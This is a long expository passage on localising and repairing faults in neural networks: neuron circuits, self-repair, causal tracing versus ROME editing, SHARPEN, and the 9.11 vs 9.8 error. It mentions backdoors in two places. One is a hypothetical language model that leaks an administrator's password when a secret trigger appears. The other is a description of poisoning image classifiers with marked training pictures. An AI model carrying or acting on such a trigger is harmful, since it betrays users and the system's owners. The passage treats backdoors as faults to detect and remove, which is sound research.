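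It also does not show that the task requires such a unit. In an experiment described by Meta AI (2020), researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity clearly reduced accuracy. A network can therefore rely on its bed unit even though another network could recognise bedrooms equally well without one.

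Better networks may also be harder to damage by removing units. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same pictures and compared the five that did best on new pictures with the five that did worst. As the researchers removed more and more units, the best networks kept their accuracy for longer.

The choice of activation function can determine whether single neurons specialise in different tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines networks trained on several tasks from cognitive psychology. When the neurons used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, 74% of them specialised in one of the two tasks compared. When they used tanh, which keeps activity between −1 and 1, single neurons did not specialise in this way, but the tasks separated along directions that combined many neurons.

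### Neuron circuits in a language model

Many researchers expected single neurons to be poor units for explaining language models, partly because of superposition, so they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs are necessary.

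The researchers used a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next word should be "does" rather than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. For each of the benchmark's four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

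Each circuit consisted of the neurons with the highest attribution scores. Faithfulness measured how well the model's preference for the right form of the verb survived when the activity of every neuron outside the circuit was replaced with its average. In the reverse test, called completeness, the activity of the circuit's own neurons was replaced instead, which should make the preference disappear.

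Changing where activity was measured and how effects were attributed made neurons look much better as units for circuits than they had before. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of an MLP layer's second weight matrix, which are already mixed together for the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activity just before that matrix, where each number belongs to one neuron, and obtained circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, RelP, treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a number fixed at its value for the current input, and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

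With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. These circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model itself, whereas an SAE only approximates the model's activity and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

This result is strong evidence that neurons are useful units of analysis, but weaker evidence that they have individual functions. The benchmark shows that the 200 neurons jointly matter for subject-verb agreement, subject to the usual doubts about replacing everything outside a circuit. It does not show what each neuron computes, so an engineer investigating a wrong verb would have 200 candidates to check.

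A second experiment comes closer to assigning operations to neurons. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which it can answer by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for the Dallas question, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions written by another system, and sorted these into six groups. They then multiplied each group's activity by a chosen factor. For five of the groups, the model's top answer changed in the way the descriptions suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions.

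The experiment is good evidence that some neurons have a fairly specific role. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, as well as the factor for each group, between −4 and 4, so the test was less strict than it could have been. The explanation also left out most of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

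### Attention heads with named roles

The standard example of attention heads with named roles comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", and the model prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases. The paper measures this preference by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The average difference is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

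A simple procedure gives the right answer: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. Three of their seven classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They give most weight to the first "John" and add information to the stream about where it was.
- S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence. They carry this information there from the second "John", which makes the next heads give less weight to "John". (The S stands for "subject".)
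- Name mover heads also act at the end. They give most weight to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Two more classes, previous token heads and induction heads, provide another way to detect the repetition. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which may limit the loss when the model is wrong. The last class, backup name movers, normally does little in these sentences.

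The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output, using path patching at each step. Path patching is a version of activation patching that changes the signal only along chosen connections. They took the replacement signals from similar sentences with three unrelated names, which give no clue to the right answer.

They then tested separately whether the name movers copy names. They took the stream at a name, applied only the weights a head uses to copy information, and converted the result into logits. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This resembles running `insert` on its own, because the description "copies the name it looks at" predicts the right output for any name. The evidence for some other roles is weaker. The researchers say they lacked time for further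 checks on the duplicate token heads and did not work out how the induction heads produce their signal about position.

If this explanation is right and the model discards repeated names, it should also have trouble when both names are repeated. The researchers tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that "Mary" also occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

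It is hard to call any of the heads faulty here. "Mary" does occur twice, so a head that detects repetitions is working as described. The mistake seems to be in the overall procedure, which uses repetition as a sign that a name is the wrong answer. Similarly, a program can call a correct `insert` function when it shouldn't insert anything. Wang and colleagues caution that they do not fully understand what the heads do in these sentences, and that someone could have thought of such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

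### When later parts make up for a removal

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to supply the name in their place. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Four closely resembled ordinary name movers even before the removal, and the rest behaved in various other ways.

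The full circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference when the researchers replace the signals of all other heads with averages, but it does not contain everything the model can use. If it did, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. The researchers searched for sets of heads that broke this rule and found some that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

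Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

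The study measured compensation by comparing two effects. The direct effect is how much a part's output, added to the residual stream, contributes to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the part is removed and the later layers respond. When a layer in the middle of the model was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the logit. Often a single later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed.

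Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models while they processed ordinary text, including a million tokens for one model with a billion weights. They define self-repair, for a head that helps the right answer, as

self-repair = direct effect of the head − actual fall in the logit.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

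Removing a component can have a small total effect for at least three reasons, which have different implications for an engineer. One is that a backup head takes over, so disabling a head that gives a wrong answer may lead another head to give the same answer.

Self-repair can also appear when later neurons stop cancelling the removed head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though the head's net contribution was only 0.3 and no other part has taken over its job. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often did much of this cancelling, but that they differed between prompts. When they removed one particular head, each neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on at most 16% of the tokens examined.

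The remaining cause is largely a by-product of the experiment. Before the model calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller number makes everything else slightly larger. If the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the division enlarges the rest by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or about 14.8. The logit falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as only a rough guide.

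The size of the LayerNorm effect depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head, the enlargement occurred on every token examined when they replaced the head's activity with zeros, but on 91% when they replaced it with activity from other text. They therefore advise against using zeros. Morcos and colleagues had preferred zeros for image networks, where replacing a unit's activity with its average did more damage than replacing it with zeros.

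Compensation makes removal a less reliable test of whether a part matters, but rarely makes it useless. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when compensation reduces their measured effect. In their experience, models do not compensate for the loss of induction heads or of heads that look at the previous token, perhaps because these heads do basic work that many prompts require.

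### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Removing a whole layer does little damage in many networks, even though a layer contains many heads or thousands of neurons. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a 2016 experiment by Veit and colleagues on image networks. Removing a layer did little harm in networks where each layer adds to a running stream, but did much more in networks without this arrangement. The 2023 paper repeats the experiment on a transformer and finds that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

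Language models tolerate losing or reordering layers better than most Java programs would tolerate losing a file or running two steps in the wrong order. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in language models without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

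*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that replacing a model's middle layers with copies of the centre layer harmed performance much more than removing them, which suggests that the layers do not all do the same thing. In Llama 2 7B, each repetition pushed the residual stream further from the patterns the later layers were trained on. The paper compares this to a painter who adds wheels to the same canvas several times.

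A model that can do a task after losing any one of several layers may fail after losing all of them. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model could still pick the right name unless they removed the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, it no longer could.

Lad and colleagues propose, based on experiments with eight models, that language models work in four stages. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, such as words. The next layers gather information about the task and about the people and things in the text. Layers in the second half of the model turn this information into candidates for the next token. The last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that are no longer relevant. A stage can cover many layers, which would explain why a model can still work when one layer is removed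 or two are run in the wrong order.

These results support a distinct role for the first layer, since later layers cannot make up for its loss. At most, they support treating the middle layers as a broad stage of processing. But these experiments measure averages, which can hide specific damage, as happened with the bed unit. A middle layer could be essential for one kind of question even if removing it hardly changes the average. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiments and measure each behaviour separately.

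### Layers that partly cancel the previous one

It may also be hard to assign a function to one layer because neighbouring layers can partly cancel what each other adds to the stream. A "layer" here is a whole block, with its attention and MLP parts. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared these additions using cosine similarity, which is negative when two additions partly oppose each other. In five of seven families of language models, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two additions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

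The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and appeared only between immediate neighbours. It results from training. In one model it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. It was missing from GPT-2 and from Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because they are designed differently.

The cancelling is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in different directions of its input. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. At −1, the layer removes the part of its input in that direction entirely, and at 0.5 it adds half as much again.

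The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, for instance, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the final "202", and the next might keep only "million". This would fit the finding that cancelling is most common for tokens whose meaning depends on their surroundings, such as digits and punctuation. At a line break, the layers opposed each other in an average of 12.4 of the model's 31 neighbouring pairs, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability".

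If the hypothesis is right, an engineer who looked only at the first of the two layers could mistake normal operation for a fault. The first layer would write "thousand", which is a wrong description of the number, but this would be harmless as long as the next layer removed it. If the model got the number wrong, the fault might be that the next layer had left "thousand" in place.

A layer can also counteract changes to the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer added something in the same direction, especially early in the model. An engineer who corrects one layer's output therefore has to check how much of the correction remains after the next layer.

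## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to repair it

In the sorting program, finding the faulty line also showed the programmer where to make the repair. Researchers can test whether the same is true of a neural network by locating a behaviour, editing the network in several places, and checking whether the edits work best where they located the behaviour. The most thorough of these tests concern facts stored in language models.

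### Tracing a fact through a model

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the places where a model's activity carries a fact. It is a form of activation patching with three runs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher records each layer's activity at each token.
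2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but copies the clean activity back in at one site, such as one layer at one token. The later layers then continue from there.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

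tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* corrupted) ÷ (*p* clean − *p* corrupted).

If restoring a site raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, its tracing effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 43%. Restoring a single layer usually has a small effect, so researchers tend to restore several neighbouring MLP layers together. The average effect over many facts is largest in the early to middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name. This suggests that those layers retrieve stored information about the subject and add it to the residual stream.

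### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues used this result to choose where their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a model. ROME edits *W*, the second table of weights in one MLP layer, and treats it as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the activity of the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name, and the value *Wk* is what the layer adds to the stream.

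Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value *v*\* that would make "Paris" the likely answer. It then changes the table so that the old key returns the new value. In its simplest form, the change is

new *W* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k* · *k*),

where *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row produces the whole table of changes, which is what "rank-one" means. The new table returns exactly *v*\* for the key *k*. For any other key *x*, the value changes by

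(*v*\* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *x*) ÷ (*k* · *k*).

If *x* is perpendicular to *k*, nothing changes. If the product of the last two factors is 0.6, the other subject receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. ROME reduces this spillover by adjusting the formula with statistics about the keys of many other subjects.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sketch how an engineer might use ROME to fix a fault. In their example, the model behind a web service reveals the administrator's password whenever a secret trigger comes before a certain prompt. Causal tracing finds the MLP layer whose restoration does most to recover the password, and ROME changes that layer's response so that the model ends its answer instead of revealing the password. This would be localised debugging if the layer found by tracing is a good place to edit.

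### Whether the trace predicts where edits work

Hase and colleagues tested that assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They used 652 facts that the model completed correctly, from a dataset that supplies a false alternative for each fact. For example, the correct location for the Autonomous University of Madrid is Spain, and the edit should change the model's answer to Sweden. They traced each fact and then used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers separately.

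Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) ÷ (1 − *p* before).

An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.01 to 0.9 scores 0.9. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt. A neighbourhood score falls if the edit changes the answer for similar subjects, such as Ripollès, for which the answer should still be Spain.

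If tracing showed where to edit, a fact with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easy to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together.

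| Information used | Variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variation.

This figure makes the result look slightly more decisive than it is, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%. The main result also held for a second model, for a second dataset, when the researchers located facts by setting activity to zero, and even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

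These edits replace right answers with wrong ones, whereas an engineer would want to correct a real error, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.8. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. Besides ROME, they tried MEMIT, which spreads ROME's change over several layers, and ordinary gradient descent restricted to one layer or to five. When the goal was to erase a fact, the tracing effect added at most 0.3 percentage points to the variation explained, although knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with erasing it.

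Tracing helped most with a task called fact forcing, in which Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject, as in the corrupted run, and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. When they edited five layers by gradient descent, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. The improvement is statistically clear but small, and the task has little practical use. Even for this task, they found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early to middle layer.

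### Editing single neurons

A layer may be too large a target for repair. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that particular MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express particular facts. They looked for these neurons with gradient-based attribution and tested them by raising or suppressing their activity. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes their method as changing a fact by adding scaled token embeddings to the weights of the chosen neurons.

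The same search finds neurons for grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", it picks out one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero greatly lowers the probability of plural words, including words like "both" and "several" that were not used in the search. It also lowers the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before one. The neuron therefore seems to respond partly to which words usually occur together.

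Yet silencing the neuron rarely changes the model's choice. The model picked the right word in every test sentence beforehand and in 94.8% of them afterwards. A word's probability can fall a long way and still be higher than the alternative's. Editing knowledge neurons to change facts has been similarly unreliable. In GPT-J, such edits produced the intended answer for 1.7% of facts from the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, and for 11.3% of facts from another.

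ROME is far better at producing the intended answer, but its edits can be narrow. When it changed the capitals of countries in GPT-2 XL, 96% of the edits worked on the original wording, but only 24% worked in reverse. A model that has learned that Canada's capital is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. An edit that fails this test has changed the response to certain prompts, like the line that made `sort` return [1, 2, 3] for a single input.

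Editing can also damage a model's general capabilities. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT had substantial side effects of this kind, though newer methods have greatly reduced them.

### Where a fact is carried and where to change it

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model's activity carries a fact during a run, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Because every layer adds to the same stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others have contributed. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

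They would find this surprising, because arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Lad and colleagues later found that models kept most of their accuracy after neighbouring layers were swapped, which makes the hypothesis somewhat more plausible.

In ordinary software, a programmer could similarly add a working sort routine at the end of the program instead of correcting `insert`. Every list would come out in order, even though the fault was in `insert`. So a successful edit elsewhere does not refute a localisation. A successful edit at the predicted place is also only weak evidence for the localisation, unless the researchers show that the edit works less well in other places. Many studies have skipped that comparison. Hase and colleagues list more than ten that checked a localisation by intervening at the place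 it suggested.

The defence is reasonable, but engineers wanted the trace to show them where to edit. If the two questions really are different, they must still find that out by trial after locating a fact.

### Tests of the defence since 2025

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this most directly, using two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing gave very similar results to a gradient-based method and to removing MLP layers. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing scores had dropped.

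The result for Dream is what we would expect if the defence is right, since three methods agree on where the model recalls a fact but edits succeed over a much wider range. The result for LLaDA shows that the place where a model recalls a fact can coincide with the place where edits succeed. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares one layer with another, whereas they asked whether the trace of an individual fact adds anything once the layer is known.

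Other recent evidence mostly counts against choosing layers by tracing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further work with more models in which the choice of layer again predicted success better than tracing did, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can move the trace. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they show why a trace from one prompt is a poor basis for choosing a layer to repair.

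Tracing still does better than some alternatives. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Three of the gains were under half a percentage point and the fourth was 4.1 points, while the fifth measure fell by 2.4 points. A fixed set of middle layers would have been a harder comparison. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to select six neighbouring layers for each model it edits. In one model, the peak of the trace moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

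### From suspicious lines to suspicious neurons

Software engineers have their own methods for locating faults, and some have adapted them to networks. Spectrum-based fault localisation compares which lines of a program run in failing tests and which run in passing tests. A line that runs mostly in failing tests is suspicious. One common formula, called Ochiai, is

suspiciousness = *f* ÷ √(*F* × (*f* + *p*)),

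where *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and *F* is the total number of failing tests.

Suppose a programmer tests the faulty sorting program on five lists. It fails on [2, 1, 3] and [2, 3, 1] and passes on [3, 2, 1], [4, 4] and [5]. The return lines then have these scores:

| Line | Failing tests | Passing tests | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return items + [x]` | 2 | 1 | 0.82 |
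| `return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:]))` | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| `return items` | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| `return [first] + insert(x, rest)` | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| `return [x]` | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The faulty line ranks first, although it also runs in a passing test. That test passes because putting the new element at the wrong end makes no difference with [4, 4]. The second line in the table is correct but scores almost as high because it calls the function that contains the fault. The programmer can use the scores to decide which lines to read first, then check them against the specification to find which one is wrong.

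To apply the formula to neurons, an engineer has to decide how much activity counts as "running". Suppose a network gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong, and a neuron is active on 8 of those 10 and on 12 of the other 90. Its suspiciousness is 8/√(10 × 20), or 0.57. A neuron that is active on 9 of the wrong pictures and 81 of the right ones scores only 0.30. But the first neuron might be correctly detecting snow in a network that has trouble with snowy scenes, and the engineer has no specification of what the neuron should do to check it against.

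### Locating and repairing neurons with SHARPEN

Newer tools use more elaborate scores and then change the suspicious neurons. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests one such tool, SHARPEN, on three kinds of fault in image classifiers and small networks for tabular data. One kind is a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding marked pictures to the training data. The network then works normally except when a picture contains the mark, such as a small block of pixels, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose.

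SHARPEN scores neurons by their approximate Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its contribution when the parts are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This helps when, as in the earlier example, the output is the larger of two neurons' activities and both are 1. Whichever neuron is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a value of 1/2 instead of zero. Exact values take far too long to compute for a large network, so SHARPEN estimates them in a single backward pass.

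For a backdoor, the repair has three steps:

1. SHARPEN runs the attacked network and a clean version of it on the same marked picture. It ranks the layers by the average difference between the two networks' Shapley values.
2. Within the most suspicious layers, it ranks individual neurons by the same difference and selects the top few.
3. It searches for better weights for those neurons. The search tries a batch of random changes, scores the resulting networks, and draws the next batch from around the best ones.

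The score in the last step rewards removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy on clean pictures, and penalises large changes to the weights. It also rewards making the network's activity on marked pictures resemble its activity on clean ones. This last reward is the closest thing in SHARPEN to a specification of what the inside of the network should do.

The table shows percentage changes from the values before repair. The backdoor figures are averages over three attacks, and the unfairness figures are averages over five tests.

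| Fault | Network | Reduction in fault | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | VGG13 | 98.7% | −1.0% |
| Backdoor | ResNet18 | 99.97% | +4.7% |
| Backdoor | VGG16 | 91.9% | −5.3% |
| Pictures altered to fool the network | VGG13 | 95.0% | −0.7% |
| Pictures altered to fool the network | ResNet18 | 99.8% | −0.4% |
| Unfairness by race, gender or age | Two small networks | 78.1% | −1.8% |

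Most of these repairs did little damage to accuracy, but removing one backdoor from VGG16 lowered its accuracy by 11.3%, from 91% to about 80%. After another backdoor was repaired, roughly 13% of marked pictures still triggered it. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes, as it did when the bed unit was removed in an earlier experiment.

Unlike causal tracing, SHARPEN's localisation made a large difference to the repair. Changing its top-ranked neurons cut the success of a backdoor in VGG13 by 99.1%, while changing the same number of random neurons cut it by 0.5%. For racial unfairness, the reductions were 90.8% and 36.4%. But unlike Hase and colleagues' analysis, this comparison doesn't separate the choice of layer from the choice of neurons. If the random neurons were spread over the whole network, some of SHARPEN's advantage could come from changing neurons in a better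 layer.

Backdoors are also unusually easy to locate. The researchers added them in ten extra rounds of training, so comparing the networks before and after shows what the attack changed. But an engineer who still had the clean network could go back to using it, and for most errors that a network learns in ordinary training, no clean version exists. For unfairness, SHARPEN has to rely on inputs that the network treats unfairly and inputs that it treats properly, which is closer to the method of Openja and colleagues.

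SHARPEN's success criterion, like that method's, applies to the whole network. The results therefore show that changing a small group of neurons can be an effective remedy, but not that those neurons had malfunctioned.

### Faults in the training settings

People do choose some of the settings that shape a network, such as the loss function, the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) and the number of layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, studied faults in these settings. They collected nine real faults from the programming forum Stack Overflow and planted others in working programs by changing one setting at a time.

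The comparison with ordinary software is much closer here, because there are standards of good practice. For example, the weights in a layer should not all start at the same value. If they do, and the weights leading out of the neurons are also equal, every neuron in the layer computes the same thing and gets the same gradient, so training can never make the neurons different. An engineer who finds this in a program can identify and explain the fault without training the network. Neuralint, one of the tools in the study, works this way, checking a program against 23 rules. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor training for known symptoms, while DeepFD learns to recognise faults from examples of correct and faulty runs.

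Kim and colleagues compared these tools with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 22 faults. Recall is the share of the known fix's settings that a tool identified.

| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Recall, with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 91% |
| DeepFD | 31% | 61% |
| Neuralint | 22% | 39% |
| UMLAUT | 21% | 25% |
| DeepDiagnosis | 15% | 20% |

GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, but it made more suggestions than necessary. On average, only 39% of the fault types it named were part of the known fix.

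The last column is included because most of the faults had more than one good fix. Kim and colleagues searched for other combinations of settings that performed at least as well as the known repair, and found an average of 69 for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. So even when the researchers knew exactly which setting they had spoiled, they could often repair the program by changing something else, as with the layers of GPT-J.

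Repairs did not depend much on diagnosis either. AutoTrainer, which looks for a symptom and applies a matching remedy, typically achieved 18% of the improvement that the known fix produced. Random search, which tries settings without diagnosing anything, achieved 55%. AutoTrainer's small set of remedies probably explains part of the gap. GPT-4 typically matched the known fix, but apparently without locating the fault. In preliminary tests, telling GPT models which settings were faulty hardly changed their repairs. After GPT-4's repairs, a program that sorts news stories reached 81% accuracy whichever of the seven planted faults it had. GPT-4 seems to have recommended settings that generally suit such a task.

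A diagnosis can still tell an engineer which setting was wrong, which a successful repair may not. The repairs found by random search and similar methods changed about 80% to 90% of the settings. An engineer who adopted one of them would have a better network but would not know what the mistake had been, and could easily repeat it in the next program.

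## One arithmetic error traced to different parts of the same model

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, often answers 9.11. This error is a good test of localised debugging because nobody disputes the correct answer. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Gustavo Sandoval of New York University each looked for the cause inside the model and reported a repair. Transluce switched off neurons in the MLP layers, while Sandoval changed the output of attention heads in a single layer.

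### A description for every neuron

Transluce began with a catalogue that describes each of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons in plain English. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how they made it:

1. They ran the model on a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text, and kept the passages on which each neuron was most active.
2. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages and proposed a description of what made the neuron active. It did this 25 times.
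3. A second language model used each description to predict the neuron's activity, token by token, on passages that the first had not seen.
4. The description whose predictions correlated best with the real activity went into the catalogue.

For one neuron in the last layer, a candidate description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The average score in the catalogue is 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions written by people. A correlation of 0.61 means the predictions account for about 37% of the variation in activity.

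Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activity, so each gets two descriptions. One neuron is strongly positive on phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest, so setting it to zero removes both signals.

The descriptions are based on the passages on which a neuron is most active, and 20 of the 25 passages in each scoring test were also of this kind. They are least reliable for weaker activity, which matters for debugging because, as Choi and colleagues note, neurons with high attribution scores can have activity below this top range. The catalogue may not describe what such a neuron is responding to.

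### Switching off the Bible verses

Transluce built the catalogue into a tool called Monitor, which Meng, Huang and colleagues presented in October 2024. Monitor uses attribution to find the neurons that matter for an answer, then groups them by description. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a language model shortens the descriptions, a program clusters those with similar meanings, and the language model names each cluster.

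For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the clusters included Bible verses and dates, among them the date of the September 11 attacks. This suggests that the model may have put 9.11 higher because it treated the numbers as verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September.

Meng and colleagues tested this on 1,280 comparisons by setting groups of neurons to zero.

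| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 chosen at random | 54% to 57% |
| 500 "Bible verse" neurons | 76% |
| Combined set of suspect neurons | 79% in their table, 77% in their text |

The untouched model had an error rate of 45%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off the Bible neurons reduced it to 24%. With 1,280 comparisons, chance alone would typically change the error rate by only one or two percentage points.

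The random neurons are a weak control, however. Five hundred neurons are about 0.1% of the total, and *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that accuracy on four standard tests drops to zero in this model only when nearly 10% of all neurons are removed at random. Removing neurons with unusually large weights did more damage than random removal would suggest, lowering accuracy on one test from 49.6% to 29.5%. A stronger control would be 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions and have equally high attribution scores, but are unrelated to verses or dates.

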